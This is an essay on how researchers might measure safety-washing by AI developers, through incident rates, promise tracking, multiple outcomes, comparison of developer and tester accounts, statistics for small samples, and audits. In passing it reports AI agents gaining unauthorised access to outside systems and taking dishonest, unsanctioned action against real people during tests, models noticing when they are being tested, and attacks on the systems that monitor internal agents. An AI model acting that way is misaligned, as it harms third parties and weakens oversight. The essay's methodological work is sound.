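Incidents happen in real use, so test awareness matters less. But incident counts rise with the number of users. Suppose one developer has 500 million users and 50 recorded incidents, and another has 5 million users and 5 incidents. The first has ten times as many incidents, but the second has ten times as many per user. Dividing by users helps, but this relies on the developers' own user figures and doesn't correct for reporters' greater interest in famous companies.

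There is also no agreed unit of counting. AISI's *Incident Report* on the July tests describes 10 runs out of 122, across several models, in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gives 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, including cases of that kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives 9 runs out of 43 for Mythos 5 alone. The three figures are compatible, but someone compiling a database could derive a rate of 8, 16 or 21 per 100 runs from them.

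Incident counts also depend on how hard a developer looks. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found a fourth in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A researcher counting published incidents would record these four for Anthropic and none for a developer that never searched.

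Outside tests are more independent, but the same problem can arise. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A simple count of flaws would rank Anthropic below a company that had refused outside testing. Researchers should therefore compare developers only on tests they all took under similar conditions, and record refusals separately.

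*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Different instructions or settings can cause such differences without dishonesty, but most reports omit the details needed to tell whether they did.

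Spending and staffing are the easiest outcomes to manipulate. Suppose a developer has 60 people on safety and moves 40 engineers from its "product" team to its "alignment" team, where they do the same work as before, teaching models to follow instructions. Its safety staff grows by two-thirds. The "alignment" label would be defensible, since many researchers consider instruction-following part of alignment, but Ren and colleagues found that common alignment benchmarks mostly measure capability. Spending is also an input, so a company can spend a lot on safety research and ignore the results.

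Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish the share of their computing power for running models that goes to privileged internal work, such as AI research. A similar figure for safety work would be useful if developers agreed on what counts as safety work and someone outside the company checked the records.

### Checking promises against a rule fixed in advance

Researchers can check whether a developer did what it promised even if they don't agree on what makes AI safe. This check shows how reliable the developer's promises are, not how safe its models are.

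Suppose Fennick publishes this in January 2027:

> Before we release any model that reaches our High threshold for cyberattacks, an independent organisation will test its safeguards for at least three weeks. We will publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of release.

A researcher could take it from text to verdict as follows:

1. **Save a dated copy.** Developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number, as Zhu found.
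2. **Split the promise into parts.** Here there are three: a test by outsiders before release, a length of at least three weeks, and a published summary within 30 days.
3. **Write the resolution rule.** The promise takes effect if Fennick's own system card places a model at High. "Release" means the first day customers can use the model. "Independent" means that Fennick doesn't own the tester and can't veto its findings. "Three weeks" means 21 days of access.
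4. **Ask Fennick to object.** If it reads the promise differently, it has two weeks to explain why. The dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework began only after the company had released the model.
5. **Collect evidence at the deadline.** Fennick releases a High model on 1 March, so the deadline is 31 March. Its system card mentions "testing by external experts" but gives no name or dates, and no summary appears.
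6. **Give each part a verdict, and date any correction.** In May the tester reveals that it had access for eight days in February.

| Part | Verdict on 31 March | Verdict in May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside test before release | Done, according to Fennick only | Done, confirmed by the tester |
| At least three weeks | No public evidence | Not done |
| Summary within 30 days | Not done | Not done |

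On 31 March, the researcher can mark the summary "not done" because Fennick promised to publish it and anyone can see that it didn't. The researcher can't judge the length of the test in the same way, because a company can run a three-week test without announcing the dates. The researcher also needs the verdicts "not triggered", if Fennick never releases a High model, and "withdrawn", if it deletes the promise first.

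A developer with good reasons for secrecy can still provide evidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a general summary and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outsiders. Fennick, for example, could publish the test dates without describing the safeguards.

Keeping "no public evidence" separate also turns the score into a range. Suppose 20 of Fennick's promises have reached their deadlines, and it has kept 11 and broken 3, with no public evidence on the other 6. The share it has kept is between 11/20 and 17/20, or 55% to 85%. If a competitor with 20 promises due has kept 9 and broken none, with no evidence on 11, its range is 45% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so the evidence doesn't settle which company is more reliable. Counting missing evidence as failure would put Fennick ahead, and leaving out the unknown cases would put the competitor ahead.

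### Does tracking promises reward trivial ones?

Publishing a list of broken promises could penalize developers for making commitments, since those that promise nothing can't appear on it. Developers might then stay silent or promise only what they already do. Some of the climate evidence fits this worry. Hotel marketers understated their sustainability work for fear of accusations, and emissions targets disappeared more often in countries with carbon pricing or mandatory disclosure.

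The usual reply is to score ambition separately. Before the outcome is known, raters who can't see the company's name could judge how serious a risk the promise addresses, how much it would cost to keep, and whether the company would do the same without it. Here is how that might look for three invented developers:

| Developer | Promises due | Kept | Average ambition (0 to 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
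| Fennick | 10 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Oakmere | 10 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Pellan | 0 | No score | No score |

Oakmere has a perfect record, but readers can see that its promises were easy to keep. Pellan has no record, which is different from a good one. The table doesn't combine the two scores, because that would require deciding how many easy promises count as much as one hard one.

This answers only part of the objection. Ambition is a matter of judgement, and raters might agree about it no better than the Cheap Talk Index's annotators agreed about specificity, so researchers should publish the raters' level of agreement with the scores. A newspaper may also report that Fennick broke three promises and leave out the ambition scores. The law could reduce the incentive to stay silent by requiring every developer to make certain commitments, though California's SB 53 largely lets developers choose what to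 commit to.

Researchers can also distinguish a missed promise that the developer explains from one it abandons without saying so. If Fennick had announced in February that its tester was available for only eight days, it would still have broken the promise, but its customers would have known about it.

### Several imperfect outcomes side by side

A second design uses several outcomes with different weaknesses, because no single outcome is good enough. The researcher chooses the outcomes before looking at the results, takes them from different sources where possible, publishes each one separately, and then tests whether the ranking holds when the outcomes are weighted differently.

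Suppose the three outcomes are results of common outside tests, the share of promises kept, and how quickly the developer fixes flaws that outsiders report, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Developer | Outside tests | Promises kept | Fixing flaws | Equal weights | Half the weight on outside tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 55 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
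| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40.0 | 42.5 |

B leads with equal weights, and A leads if outside tests count for half, so the choice of weights determines which comes first. C is last on every outcome, so it would be last under any weights. The researcher can report that C did worst and that the order of A and B is undecided.

To look for safety-washing, the researcher would compare each developer's talk score with each of the three outcomes separately instead of subtracting a single total. A developer whose talk far exceeds all three outcomes deserves investigation. If its talk exceeds only one, that outcome may be a flawed measure.

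Adding outcomes doesn't help if they share a flaw. Three benchmarks that all track capability would agree and make the ranking look robust. Desai and colleagues found that agreement between two benchmarks was better predicted by whether a language model scored both than by whether they covered the same subject. Outcomes should therefore differ in method as well as in name.

### Comparing two accounts of one test

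When a developer and an outside tester both describe the same test, researchers can compare their accounts. They first list the material findings in the tester's report, such as how often the model misbehaved and under what conditions. They then mark whether the developer reported, softened or omitted each one, much as Zhu did with changes to safety frameworks. Finally, they repeat the process starting from the developer's account, because the tester may have left things out too.

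The Mythos 5 incident allows a first trial because Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of it on the same day, 23 October 2026. Anthropic's analysis shows little sign of safety-washing on the main facts. It reports that the model's actions affected real people and organisations, gives the number of runs, and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also points out that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which is accurate and which AISI had already disclosed.

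The accounts differ more on interpretation. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less in the replayed scenario but more often remarked that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. A researcher should mark this as a dispute, not an omission, because neither explanation is established. Both sides also have something at stake, since better training would reflect well on Anthropic and AISI had to explain how its own test reached real people.

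This design measures how candid a developer is about a test, which is close to what safety-washing means, and it works even if nobody agrees on how safe the model is. Its main limitation is that it depends on which tests are available. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. A developer that allows publication only when the results are good would seem perfectly candid. The researcher should therefore also record any tests known to have taken place without a published report.

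### A dozen companies is a small sample

Bingler and colleagues could look for weak relations between talk and performance because they had more than 14,000 annual reports. Only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks. With n companies, a correlation r reaches the 5% significance level if its size exceeds:

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

Here t is a threshold from a standard statistical table, about 2.23 for 12 companies and close to 1.96 for large samples.

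| Companies | Smallest significant correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 1,500 | 0.05 |

A true correlation of 0.4 between vague promises and poor conduct would be worth knowing about, but a study of 12 companies would miss it about three times out of four. A study that did find a significant result would probably overstate the correlation, since only correlations above 0.58 would be significant with so few companies. Testing many combinations also makes false discoveries likely. Four talk scores and five outcomes give 20 correlations to test, and if none of the relations were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant result.

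Wang, Han and colleagues ran into the small-sample problem. Among their first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge. The correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The larger sample was fragile too, since leaving out a single developer's models gave correlations ranging from −0.22 to +0.39.

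Observing the same companies repeatedly doesn't solve this. Twelve developers over 20 quarters give 240 observations, which would seem to lower the threshold to about 0.13. But a cautious developer this quarter will usually be cautious next quarter. If 90% of the variation in both talk and conduct comes from lasting differences between companies, the 240 observations are worth only about 15 independent ones:

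240 / (1 + 19 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 15

Comparing each company with itself over time doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a new law or a scandal can change all 12 companies at once. Scoring hundreds of individual promises has the same limitation, because one company's promises share managers and lawyers.

If the 12 companies are the whole industry, a researcher can describe them without generalising to a larger population, for example by reporting whether the vaguest developer in 2026 also kept the fewest promises. That description doesn't justify a prediction about next year or a claim that vagueness signals bad conduct. For now, researchers will learn more from documented cases than from regressions.

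### Audits and deception law

Many verdicts in these designs will be "no public evidence", and only someone with access to a company's records can resolve those cases. Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits in which independent experts check developers' safety claims against non-public information, such as governance records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. An auditor could read Fennick's contract with its tester and confirm, without revealing anything about the safeguards, that the test lasted eight days.

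Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is the best that current practice achieves, and auditors still rely heavily on what the company provides. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and covers the whole company as well as its models. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels technically and organisationally infeasible today.

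Researchers who use audit results should therefore record each audit's level, or they may mistake a review of the company's own documents for proof. They should also record the date, since a model update can make a conclusion obsolete within days. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees also has a reason to be lenient. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

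Regulators enforcing deception law can obtain evidence that a company doesn't volunteer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, without having to prove intent. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that it sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Such demands can produce the internal records needed to establish what a company intended.

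California's SB 53 applies even more directly to safety promises. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The law will address only some cases, because it works best against specific claims. Fennick's remark about "testing by external experts" is literally true, and a regulator would have to show that it misled people who had read the original promise. Investigators may keep what they collect confidential, and companies often settle without admitting anything. The subpoenas themselves are not evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI deceived anyone. A researcher tracking either company's promises should revise the verdicts only if the inquiry produces documents or findings about a particular promise.
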